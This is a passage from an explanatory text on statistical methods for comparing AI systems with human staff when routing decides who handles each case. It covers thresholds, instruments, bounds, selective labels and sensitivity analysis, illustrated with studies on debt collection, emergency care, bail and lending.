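| Raw gap (AI on 80–100, staff on 60–80) | 89% | 86% | +3 points |
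| Effect at a score of 80 | 80% | 90% | −10 points |
| Effect on AI-kept chats (80–100) | 89% | 94% | −5 points |

Regression discontinuity recovers the −10. Comparing average results on each side for chats within 5 points of the threshold would give −6.8, because the AI's results improve quickly as the score rises. Analysts therefore fit a line to the results on each side and compare the two lines at 80. A wider range of scores includes more chats, but a straight line may fit them less well.

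Fitting lines up to the edge of the data also reduces precision. With 2,500 chats on each side, the 95% interval is about ±3.9 points, twice as wide as random assignment of the same chats would give. Matching the precision of random assignment would take four times as many chats.

Several checks can reveal a violation of the continuity assumption. If clerks can see the scores, they might retag angry customers' chats so that the scores rise from 79 to 81 and the AI takes them. An unusual number of chats would then appear just above 80. Features that existed before routing, such as the topic or the customer's history, should not jump at the threshold. Results should not jump at false thresholds such as 70 or 90, where the handler stays the same. The analyst can also leave out the chats closest to 80, which are the easiest to manipulate, and see whether the estimate changes.

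Human effort can also jump at the threshold. Palomba and colleagues cite an experiment in which people became more accurate on some cases when they knew the AI had deferred to them. If clerks try harder on escalated chats, their results just below 80 overstate how well they would do on the chats the AI keeps.

### Two scenarios for AI systems that defer

Palomba and colleagues use the system's deferral score as the running variable. They distinguish two scenarios, based on which answers the analyst has.

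In the first, the analyst can rerun the model on the deferred cases and average the differences in accuracy between the human and the model. Multiplying this average by the share of cases deferred gives the more common measure, the accuracy of the human and AI team minus that of the model alone. In one test on hate speech, the model deferred 10% of the texts, and humans were 29.5 points more accurate than the model on those. The team was therefore only 3 points more accurate than the model alone across all the texts.

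In the second scenario, the analyst has the model's answers only for the cases it kept. This applies to a hospital that has started sending some patients to an AI, or to an outside auditor when the system's owner won't share the unused predictions. The analyst can estimate the effect only at the threshold. Neither scenario shows how well humans would have handled the AI-kept cases away from the threshold.

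Palomba and colleagues tested seven deferring systems on a synthetic dataset and four real ones, covering everyday images, galaxies, hate speech and chest X-rays. In three of the real datasets, the "human" answer is the label from one randomly chosen annotator, so the results illustrate the method more than they measure expert performance.

In the first scenario, deferral helped on every dataset except the galaxies, where humans were often less accurate than the model. On the X-rays, when the model kept 80% of the images, humans were 20.9 percentage points more accurate than the model on the deferred ones. The gain was 26.2 points for male patients, and smaller and not statistically significant for female patients. The test set had only about 176 deferred images at this setting, too few to support Palomba and colleagues' inference that deferral benefits men but not women.

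The second scenario worked well on the synthetic data. At the threshold, humans were 35.6 points less accurate than the model when the model kept 20% of cases, and 48.5 points more accurate when it kept 60%. The difference was not significant when the model kept 40% or 50%, which is where the team's accuracy peaked. This suggests that if humans do clearly better than the model on cases at the threshold, the model is keeping too many.

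On the real data, most threshold estimates were too imprecise to be useful because the test sets had only about 880 to 5,000 cases, few of them near the threshold. For one hate speech system, humans were an estimated 34.8 percentage points more accurate than the AI at the threshold, but the p-value implies a confidence interval of very roughly 18 to 51 points. Some estimates on the galaxy data were statistically significant, but they failed the checks based on false thresholds and case counts because the scores bunched around a single value.

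### Debt collection on both sides of 300 yuan

A Chinese consumer lender used both a threshold and a random draw to divide debts between AI and human callers. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed the lender's records from April 2021 to December 2023, covering debts that entered collection before December 2022. The AI callers then in use sorted each reply into one of seven categories, answered from scripts and sounded obviously synthetic. The study is valuable for its method, but it doesn't show how well a current AI would collect debts.

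Human callers handled every borrower's first late payment. From the second late payment on, debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less of principal outstanding nearly always stayed with the AI, while larger debts went to humans by the sixth day after the due date. Choi and colleagues measured total repayments by a given day, discounted at 24% a year, as a share of the amount initially overdue.

After 30 days, the AI had collected 73.3% at the threshold and humans 82.4%, a difference of about 9 points. After a year, the AI's shortfall was 4.6 points, with a 95% interval from 3.8 to 5.2. The gap narrowed because the AI kept calling almost twice a day, while human callers collected little more after the first month.

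The borrowers on either side had similar ages, education, credit scores and overdue amounts. The number of debts very close to the line did look suspicious, with 2,042 in the half yuan up to 300 and 1,317 in the half yuan above it. Choi and colleagues attribute this to round numbers, since debts also cluster at 200 and 400 yuan and the lender never told borrowers about the rule. Leaving out debts within 2 yuan of the line barely changed the shortfall, which was 9.4 points after a month and 4.4 after a year. Repayment did not jump significantly at 200 or 400 yuan.

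Borrowers just above the 300-yuan line were called by humans instead of the AI, but they also got two to four times as many calls in the first 25 days. Humans also phoned borrowers' relatives and colleagues much more often. Such calls made up 34% of human calls on day 15 and 2% of AI calls. The threshold result therefore measures the effect of the lender's whole human collection process. An AI that called as often, and called the same people, might have had a smaller shortfall.

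The result for the first few days is harder to interpret, because the AI also started on some debts above the line. The usual correction divides the jump in results by the jump in the share of cases that the AI handled. On day 2, the AI's shortfall at the line was 3.8 points. Choi and colleagues say in one passage that about 80% of debts just above the line began with AI, and in another that 20% did. The corrected shortfall is 19 points if the share was 80% and about 5 points if it was 20%.

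#### The randomised sample

Every month, the lender also randomly selected 10% of the larger debts on which borrowers were late for the second time. For a random half of these debts, the AI called the borrowers on days 2 to 5 and humans took over on day 6. Humans made all the calls for the other half.

| | At the 300-yuan threshold | In the randomised sample |
|---|---|---|
| Debts | About 300 yuan of principal | Over 300 yuan, about 8,600 on average |
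| AI group | AI almost permanently | AI for four days, then humans |
| Comparison group | Humans from day 6 at the latest | Humans throughout |
| Shortfall by day 5 | 5.0 points | 12.1 points |
| Shortfall by day 30 | 9.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Shortfall by day 360 | 4.6 points | 0.7 points |

The shortfalls move in opposite directions after day 5 because humans took over the AI's debts in the randomised sample, while the AI kept its debts at the threshold. The humans made up most of the difference, and the AI fell further behind. *Better than Human?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes the threshold comparison as "permanent versus temporary assignment to AI". The lender can't conclude from the 0.8-point shortfall that AI could safely keep large debts permanently. The 9-point shortfall doesn't apply to large debts either, since only about 5% of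 all debts were below the 300-yuan threshold.

Choi and colleagues set no non-inferiority margin. With a 2-point margin, four days of AI calls followed by human calls would be non-inferior on the amount repaid after a year, because the interval for the shortfall runs from about 0.4 to 1.0 points. The same service would fail on later missed payments, because borrowers whom the AI had called first were 2.3 points more likely to miss their next monthly payment, with an interval from about 1.8 to 2.8.

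#### A better AI and a worse day 6

The lender introduced new versions of the AI gradually and assigned debts to the old and new versions at random. The clearest improvement, completed in autumn 2021, had raised collections 3.0 points by day 5. Humans then collected less on day 6, probably because the better AI had left them harder debts. Choi and colleagues put that fall at 3 points in their introduction, about the same as the AI's gain, but at 1.9 points in their detailed results. By day 10 the newer AI's lead had disappeared.

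### Using events that change who handles a case

Some routing depends partly on events that have nothing to do with the case, such as which staff are on duty. An instrumental variable, or instrument, is an event or quantity that changes who handles a case but affects the result in no other way. In its simplest form, the estimate is

Effect = change in the average result / change in the share of cases the AI handles

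Suppose that on fully staffed days, a shop's AI handles 60% of chats and the shop resolves 86.0% of all chats. When a clerk is away, the AI handles 70% and the shop resolves 85.4%. For the chats that moved to the AI because the clerk was away, the estimated effect of the AI on the resolution rate is −0.6 / 0.10, or −6 percentage points.

This calculation is wrong if the absence also affects other chats. For example, longer queues might lower the staff's success rate by 1 point on the 30% of chats they still handle. The queues would then account for 0.3 of the 0.6-point fall, and the AI's true effect would be −3 points. The formula magnifies any side effect of the instrument because it divides by the small share of chats that moved.

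#### Nurse practitioners and physicians

Hospitals face the same problem when two groups of staff share the work. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) compares physicians with nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training who can diagnose and treat patients. In December 2016, the US Veterans Health Administration began allowing nurse practitioners in its hospitals to work without a physician's supervision. The study covers 1.1 million visits to 44 emergency departments between January 2017 and January 2020.

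Nurse practitioners got the easier patients, who were younger, had fewer other illnesses and had spent less time in hospital the year before. Chan and Chen used the number of nurse practitioners on duty the day a patient arrived as an instrument. They compared patients who came to the same department at similar times of the year, week and day, when different numbers of nurse practitioners happened to be working.

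| Outcome | Nurse practitioners' patients | Physicians' patients | Corrected effect of a nurse practitioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of visit | 120 minutes | 175 minutes | +11% (18 minutes) |
| Cost of visit | $813 | $978 | +7% ($66) |
| Preventable hospital stay within 30 days | 0.8% | 1.4% | +0.25 points |

The correction reversed the sign of all three differences, but adjusting for patients' records did not. Among visits to the same department at similar times, nurse practitioners' patients cost 30% less, and they still cost 10% less after adjusting for age, illnesses, vital signs, diagnosis and earlier care. Reweighting patients using these records would probably also have given the wrong answer, even though the records are unusually detailed. The instrumental estimates hardly changed across 256 combinations of patient controls.

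The interval for deaths within 30 days runs from 0.34 percentage points fewer to 0.11 points more. About 1.2% of all patients died, so the upper end is a relative increase of about 9%.

The corrected results depend on four assumptions.

| Assumption | What it means here | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Staffing affects who treats a patient | Patients were much more likely to see a nurse practitioner when more were on duty |
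| Independence | Staffing is unrelated to how ill the arriving patients are | Departments usually set rosters months ahead, and patients' recorded health did not vary with staffing |
| Exclusion | Staffing affects results only through who treats the patient | Physicians' results did not change when nurse practitioners were present, and controls for waiting times, patient numbers and total staffing did not alter the findings |
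| Monotonicity | An extra nurse practitioner never moves a patient to a physician | The chance of seeing a nurse practitioner rose in every group examined |

Exclusion is usually the hardest assumption to defend. It is more plausible here than in the shop with the absent clerk. When departments had more nurse practitioners on duty, the extra ones mostly replaced physicians, so total staffing changed less.

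Even if all four assumptions hold, the result covers only patients whose handler depended on the roster. These patients were healthier than average, and the result doesn't apply to very ill patients whom physicians would have treated on any day. Similarly, if an AI takes the simplest chats however many clerks are at work, staffing changes can't provide a human baseline for those chats. Chan also cautioned, in an interview with Smith for the American Medical Association, *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED*, that the findings might not apply to primary care.

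The human baseline varied widely within each profession. Chan and Chen estimate that in up to 38% of random pairings of a nurse practitioner with a physician, the nurse practitioner performs better.

### From the threshold to the rest of the AI's cases

Comparing cases on either side of a threshold estimates the AI's effect only for cases near that threshold. One way to extend the estimate to the other cases the AI keeps is to assume that the AI does at least as well relative to humans at higher scores as it does at the threshold. If the threshold is 80, an AI that passes a non-inferiority test there would then also pass on everything it keeps. This assumption is plausible if the score predicts the AI's advantage over humans, but a confidence score predicts only whether the AI will be right. The AI could match staff at 80 and still do worse on the simplest chats, where staff may resolve 99%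 and the AI may make confident mistakes on 4%.

Evidence from other cases can make the assumption more or less credible. In the emergency departments, the gap was smaller on easier cases. Nurse practitioners raised costs by 7% for patients in the second-lowest quarter of complexity, 12% in the highest quarter and 25% for the most severe conditions. Such a pattern can be unreliable, as the lender's results show. At the 300-yuan line, the AI's shortfall after a year was smallest for borrowers with the best credit, at about 2 points, but in the randomised sample the same kind of borrower showed the largest lasting loss.

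A second threshold can replace part of the assumption with data. Suppose the shop's northern branch lets its AI keep chats scoring 80 or more, and its southern branch lets its AI keep those scoring 90 or more. Between 80 and 90, the AI resolves 84.5% of chats in the north and staff resolve 93% in the south. Below 80, where staff answer in both branches, southern staff resolve 1 percentage point more chats at every score. If that difference stays the same up to 90, northern staff would resolve 92% of the chats between 80 and 90, so the effect of the AI on those chats is −7.5 percentage points. Palomba and colleagues consider this approach probably the most promising for extending a threshold result. It still can't estimate the effect above 90, where neither branch has human results.

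#### Randomising within a band

The shop could learn more by randomly assigning all chats with scores from 80 to 90, half to the AI and half to staff. One month would provide 5,000 chats, and the shop could estimate the −7.5-point difference with an interval of about ±1.8 points. That interval is less than half as wide as the one at the single threshold. Random assignment also needs no fitted lines or continuity assumption, and the result would cover half of the chats the AI keeps.

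A shop considering giving its AI more work should extend the band below 80, since it has no AI results there. This exposes some customers to an AI that may do much worse than staff, so the shop should start with a narrow band and a small share of chats. For decisions based on a fixed file, it could first run the AI without acting on its output.

The shop can cover every AI-kept chat by tapering the human share instead of stopping at 90. It might send staff 50% of chats scoring 80 to 85, 20% of those from 85 to 90 and 5% of those above 90. That adds 2,000 chats a month to the 10,000 that staff already handle. After weighting the chats as in an uneven holdout, the shop could estimate the effect on all AI-kept chats as −5 points, give or take about 1.6. A flat 20% holdout would add the same work and give a slightly narrower interval, ±1.2. The taper is more precise near the threshold, which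 is useful if the shop plans to move it.

The lender's monthly draw shows that a company can randomise routine work on a large scale, although Palomba and colleagues regard deferring cases to humans at random as impractical or unethical. But the draw excluded debts of 300 yuan or less, so it produced no human baseline for the debts that the AI kept. Including a small random share of those debts in the draw would have provided one.

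## Bounds when routing or missing outcomes hide the answer

Some companies never assigned cases at random, and no outside event moved cases between the AI and staff. If their routing rule also left no human results on the kinds of case the AI takes, they can't estimate the human baseline on those cases. They can still calculate the lowest and highest values consistent with the data. Economists call these values bounds and the approach partial identification. If both bounds fall on the same side of the margin, the company can tell whether the AI does no worse than humans, even without the exact figure.

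### What the shop's records can rule out

In the example of 1,000 chats, the AI resolves 89.0% of the 700 it keeps, and staff resolve 74.3% of the 300 they receive. If the shop knows nothing else, staff might have resolved anywhere from none to all of the AI's 700 chats. The AI's effect on the resolution rate for those chats therefore lies between 89 − 100 = −11 points and 89 − 0 = +89 points. Another year of the same records would reduce the sampling error, but the range would still be 100 points wide.

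Narrowing the range requires an assumption. If the routing rule gives the AI the easier chats, humans would do at least as well on those chats as on the escalated ones. The human baseline is then at least 74.3%, and the effect is at most the raw gap of +14.7 points, so a company that reports its raw gap is reporting the value most favourable to its AI. The assumption fails if the rule gives the AI cases that people find hard, such as blurred scans.

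The shop can also apply the assumption separately to simple and hard chats. Staff resolved 96% of the simple chats they received and 70% of the hard ones. If humans would do at least that well on the AI's chats of each kind, the baseline is at least (650 × 0.96 + 50 × 0.70) / 700 = 94.1%. Reweighting gives the same figure as an estimate of the baseline. If a clerk has sent the awkward simple chats to staff, that estimate is too low, but the lower bound still holds.

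| Assumption | Human baseline on AI-kept chats | Effect on AI-kept chats | With a 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | −11 to +89 | Undecided |
| Humans do at least as well on AI-kept chats as on escalated ones | 74.3% to 100% | −11 to +14.7 | Undecided |
| The same, within simple and hard chats | 94.1% to 100% | −11 to −5.1 | Fail |

The AI would fail based on the last row, but the 96% comes from only 50 chats, so the shop would need more than one month of data to be sure.

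Passing the AI is harder. The shop would have to show that humans would resolve less than 91% of the AI-kept chats, and each assumption in the table raises only the lower bound. To lower the upper bound, the shop needs human results on similar chats or a strong assumption in their place. But if the AI resolves more than 98% of the chats it keeps, humans can't beat it by 2 points, so it passes without any human data, provided the shop has accurately recorded which chats the AI resolved.

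### Outcomes that depend on an earlier decision

A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. A screening programme confirms most cancers only after recalling the woman for tests, and a shop learns how satisfied a customer was only if she answers its survey. These outcomes are selective labels, meaning that an earlier decision determines which cases have an outcome anyone can see. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave them this name and used the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would skip a hearing only if the judge releases him.

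Outcomes are often missing only for the cases that people rejected, so past decisions can test an AI where it is stricter than people but not where it is more lenient. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that made very small loans. Repayment records showed which decision was right when the AI would have rejected someone whom a loan officer had accepted, but not when the AI would have accepted someone whom the officer had rejected, because no loan was made.

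Surveys leave outcomes missing for both AI and human cases, so the bounds are wide. If 20% of customers answer and 85% of those are satisfied, the share of all customers who are satisfied could be anywhere from 17% to 97%.

#### How an abandoned chat becomes a success

A customer who gives up on the AI and asks her bank to reverse the charge doesn't come back to the shop, so the shop counts her chat as resolved. Suppose customers left partway through 70 of the AI's 623 resolved chats. If the AI helped none of them, it resolved 553 of 700 chats, or 79.0%. Its true rate is therefore between 79.0% and 89.0%, and the worst possible effect on AI-kept cases falls from −11 to −21 percentage points.

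Customers abandon chats with staff too, so the shop should treat abandoned chats the same way for staff and the AI. It can then contact a random sample of the customers who left. If 40% of them say their problem was solved, the AI's estimated rate is (553 + 28) / 700 = 83.0%.

Sometimes no follow-up can recover the outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) examines predictions of recovery in neurological patients, where a treatment decision can make it impossible to learn whether a patient would have recovered. It applies the usual accuracy measures to patients whose outcome is certain and relies on experts' guesses for the others. A blind audit of refund claims can supply similar judgements. Reporting results separately for certain and judged outcomes lets readers see how much depends on opinion.

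### Verification bias in diagnostic tests

Medical researchers have known about a version of this problem, called verification bias, for decades. It arises when only some patients get the definitive test for an illness, and the result of an earlier test influences which patients get it. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), on predicting acute heart disease from electrocardiograms, traces the problem to 1983 work by Begg and Greenes.

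Suppose an AI reads 10,000 scans, flags 1,000 and clears 9,000. The hospital follows up all the flagged patients and a random 10% of the cleared ones.

| AI result | Patients | Followed up | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 80 | 80 |
| Cleared | 9,000 | 900 | 2 | 20 |

Among patients with a definitive result, the AI found 80 of 82 cancers, an apparent sensitivity of 97.6%. The standard correction applies the cancer rate among verified patients to everyone with the same AI result. The AI missed two cancers among the 900 verified patients it cleared, which implies about 20 among all 9,000 it cleared, so the corrected sensitivity is 80 / (80 + 20) = 80%. The AI cleared only 898 of the 1,818 verified patients without cancer, an apparent specificity of 49%. The correction raises this to 8,980 of 9,900, or 91%.

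The correction weights each verified patient among the cleared to stand for ten. It assumes that verification is unrelated to disease among patients with the same AI result. If doctors had followed up the cleared patients who had a lump, the 900 would contain too many cancers, and the corrected sensitivity would be too low. The correction can also be imprecise. With only two cancers among the cleared patients, the 95% interval for sensitivity is roughly 53% to 97%.

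Verification bias can favour humans when an AI reads old scans. If radiologists' recall decisions determined who got a biopsy, a cancer that only the AI flags may never be confirmed, and the analyst will count it as a false alarm. Counting cancers that appear later, as Kelly and colleagues did in UK screening, reduces this problem.

### What the bail studies tried

Lakkaraju and colleagues used the fact that some judges release more defendants than others. Suppose a court randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 900, and 150 of them miss their hearing. The strict judge releases 700, and 100 of them miss theirs. An algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by risk, and the analyst removes the riskiest 200. If 80 of those 200 missed their hearing, then 70 of the remaining 700 did. At the same release rate, the algorithm has 70 missed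 hearings and the strict judge has 100.

The method, called contraction, works because the algorithm only has to choose among people whose outcomes the court has seen. But the 100 defendants whom the lenient judge detained stay detained in the calculation, so contraction tests an algorithm that starts from that judge's choices and can't test one that would release more people. In 2018 the same five researchers, with Kleinberg as first author, used this approach on bail records from New York City. Later researchers treated the judge as an instrument, since chance decides which judge a defendant gets. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) extends the use of several decision-makers to training prediction models.

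One objection is that judges may have aims other than preventing missed hearings. UChicago Crime Lab (2024), which reanalysed the New York records, points out that a judge's choices may reflect personal preferences or information missing from the data, rather than mistakes about who will miss a hearing. A judge who detains a defendant to protect a witness looks mistaken if the analyst counts only missed hearings.

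The approach also needs decision-makers who disagree. If every judge detains a certain kind of defendant, the records don't show what those defendants would have done if released. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) suggest filling in those outcomes from the experts' shared decision when there is reason to think their agreement comes from expertise. If the agreement comes from a shared prejudice, the same step would build that prejudice into the human baseline.

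### A randomised trial of pretrial risk scores

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) uses an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, instead of relying on differences between judges. At a first hearing, a judge either releases an arrestee on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or sets cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risks of a missed hearing, a new crime and a new violent crime, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers randomised whether the judge saw the scores and the recommendation. Their interim data cover 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial.

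They define a correct decision by what the arrestee would do after release on a signature bond. Releasing someone who is then arrested again is a false negative, and setting cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested again is a false positive. The court can see only the false negatives.

#### The judge with and without the scores

Random assignment lets us compare false positives between two groups even though we can't count them in either. On average, the share of arrestees who would stay out of trouble if released is the same whether or not the judge sees the scores. Each of these people is either correctly released, which the court can see, or detained, which is a false positive. If the judge correctly releases 60 of every 100 arrestees without the scores and 61 with them, the scores reduced false positives by 1 per 100 arrestees. This reasoning requires that showing the judge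 the scores affects arrestees only through the judge's decision.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rate, false negatives or false positives, but they set no non-inferiority margin.

#### The scores without a judge

No court in the trial followed the recommendations automatically, so the researchers calculated bounds for a system that did. An earlier version of the paper (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives the counts for the 943 cases in which the judge did not see the scores.

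| | Scores recommend release | Scores recommend cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge releases | 510 | 195 |
| Judge sets cash bail | 89 | 149 |

As in double handling, only the disagreements affect the comparison. The court knows what happened after the 195 releases, but not what would have happened in the 89 cases in the lower left, where the judge set cash bail for people the scores would have released. If more than 89 of the 195 stayed out of trouble, the scores would have produced more false positives than the judge in this sample, whatever the 89 would have done.

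For the overall error rate, each ambiguous case can count for or against the scores, so the width of the range is 2 × 89 / 943, or about 19 percentage points. D'Amour explains how the other half of the trial, in which the judge saw the scores, narrows it. This kind of disagreement occurred in 7.4% of those cases, compared with 9.4% when the judge did not see the scores, so more of the relevant outcomes were visible and the range shrinks to at most about 15 percentage points.

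The bounds were narrow enough to show that the scores alone would lead to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions. The difference in false negatives was generally not significant. With new crime as the outcome, the analysis favours the judge if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. The results are inconclusive at lower ratios, and they don't favour the scores at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

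Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave Llama 3, an open language model, the same information about each arrestee, and it too was harsher than the judge. Llama 3 is now far out of date, but the exercise shows that the method can evaluate an AI that wasn't part of the experiment, as long as that AI can decide the old cases. The researchers describe all these results as an illustration, not as the trial's final findings.

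*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) finds that 90% of judges in its bail data did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. This seems to contradict the Wisconsin result, but the paper measures misconduct among released defendants, whereas the Wisconsin result is mainly about unnecessary cash bail. An algorithm can do better than judges at limiting misconduct and still do worse at avoiding unnecessary cash bail.

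### Limiting the uncertainty to disagreements

A company that hasn't run an experiment can use the same cancellation on its old records. In *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024) show how much this narrows the bounds compared with calculating them separately for the humans and the algorithm.

Suppose loan officers approved 600 of 1,000 applications, and the lender later runs an AI on all 1,000. A decision is correct if it approves someone who would repay or rejects someone who would default.

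| Officers | AI | Applications | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | 560 | 520 | 40 |
| Approve | Reject | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| Reject | Approve | 50 | unknown | unknown |
| Reject | Reject | 350 | unknown | unknown |

The officers were right about 535 of the applications they approved. They could have been right about anywhere from none to all of the 400 they rejected, so their accuracy is between 53.5% and 93.5%. The same calculation puts the AI's accuracy between 54.5% and 94.5%. Subtracting the officers' range from the AI's gives a difference between −39 and +41 percentage points.

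Most of that uncertainty doesn't affect the comparison. The officers and the AI both reject 350 of the applicants, so they are either both right or both wrong about each one. The AI alone rejects 40 others, and it is right about 25 of them while the officers are right about 15, which puts the AI ahead by 1 point. The AI alone approves another 50, whose outcomes are unknown because the officers rejected them, so they could move the difference by up to 5 points in either direction. The AI's accuracy is therefore between 4 points lower and 6 points higher than the officers'.

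With a 2-point margin, this range is still too wide for a verdict, but the AI passes if fewer than 80% of those 50 applicants would have defaulted. Among the applicants whom both approved, only 7% defaulted. The officers' unrecorded impressions would have to predict default remarkably well to explain a difference between 7% and 80%.

Guerdan and colleagues applied the method to about 48,000 records from a programme for high-risk patients, comparing doctors who used a risk score with the score alone. They measured, among other things, the share of patients left out of the programme who didn't need it. The score alone did worse on this measure in every group except white patients under 65, where the range included zero. Separate bounds gave a clear answer only for patients aged 65 and over. The data were a synthetic copy of real records, and the researchers don't regard the result as conclusive.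 They also had to limit how strong hidden confounding could be, because the ranges tend to be uninformative otherwise.

Work from 2026 also shows how much more can be estimated with that kind of assumption. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*) study whether an organisation could replace its algorithm with one that is more accurate for two groups and no less fair. With no assumption about the missing outcomes, they can sometimes construct an alternative that is better whatever those outcomes are. If recorded features explain which outcomes are missing, they can estimate the best available trade-offs exactly, with confidence sets. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) makes the same assumption and evaluates predictions with a doubly robust estimator, the combination of two models described under reweighting.

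Missing outcomes can also distort the next version of an AI. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining only on accepted cases can lead to a model arbitrarily far from the one complete data would produce. For example, a lender whose AI wrongly rejects a whole group never sees those people repay, so it has no data to correct the error. The paper proposes keeping rejected cases in the training data and assuming the worst within a plausible range of outcomes.

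### How much hidden confounding would overturn a pass

Assuming no hidden confounding gives a single estimate, while allowing for any amount usually gives a range too wide to be useful. Sensitivity analysis allows for limited confounding and calculates how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion.

One common version, which Guerdan and colleagues use, describes that strength by a number Λ (lambda). Take chats that look the same in the records. Λ is the largest factor by which unrecorded information can raise or lower a chat's odds of going to a human. If Λ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. If Λ is 2, a clerk's impression of a chat can at most double or halve the odds. It follows that

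lowest human failure rate on AI-kept cases = human failure rate after reweighting / Λ

Suppose an AI resolves 95% of the chats it keeps, and reweighting puts the human baseline at 94%, a failure rate of 6%.

| Λ | Lowest human failure rate | Highest human baseline | Largest shortfall of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 94% | none (1 point ahead) |
| 1.5 | 4% | 96% | 1 point |
| 2 | 3% | 97% | 2 points |
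| 3 | 2% | 98% | 3 points |

With a 2-point margin, the AI passes as long as Λ is below 2. If sampling error adds 1 point to the shortfall, that limit drops to about 1.5.

Whether 1.5 is reassuring depends on how much information the router used that is missing from the records. The shop can estimate how much this matters by leaving out a recorded feature and seeing how far the result moves. In the example of 1,000 chats, humans fail on 25.7% of the escalated chats and would fail on 5.9% of the AI-kept ones, so an analyst who didn't know which chats were hard would need a Λ of at least 4.4 to cover the true value. A pass that holds only up to 1.5 is weak if the records might lack anything nearly as important as difficulty, but much stronger if a program did all the routing and the shop saved almost everything the program used.

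### When the range straddles the margin

The shop should fix the largest plausible Λ in advance, along with its margin. It then calculates the smallest and largest shortfalls possible up to that Λ and widens the range for sampling error. The AI passes if the whole range is below the margin and fails if the whole range is at or above it. If the range straddles the margin, the shop has not shown non-inferiority and shouldn't claim it, even if the middle of the range is below the margin.

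When the result is undecided, the shop must still choose who handles the cases in the meantime. Since the burden of proof is on the AI, the human should handle them by default. Ben-Michael and colleagues use a strict form of this rule, in which the algorithm overrides the judge only for groups of cases where it would do better even in the worst case. In Dane County, that left the vast majority of decisions to the judge. A non-inferiority version would let the AI handle a group of cases if its worst possible shortfall there is below the margin.

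The shop's next step depends on why the range is wide. More of the same records will narrow the range if the cause is sampling error, but if the cause is missing results, the shop needs new kinds of data, such as a human holdout, a blind audit or calls to customers who left.

A little new data can be enough when the disagreements are few. The lender in the example needs only the default rate among applicants whom its officers reject and its AI approves. Suppose it lends to 25 new such applicants, chosen at random, and 5 default. The 95% interval for the group's default rate is about 7% to 41%, far below the 80% at which the AI would fail. Even at 41%, the AI would be about 2 percentage points more accurate than the officers.
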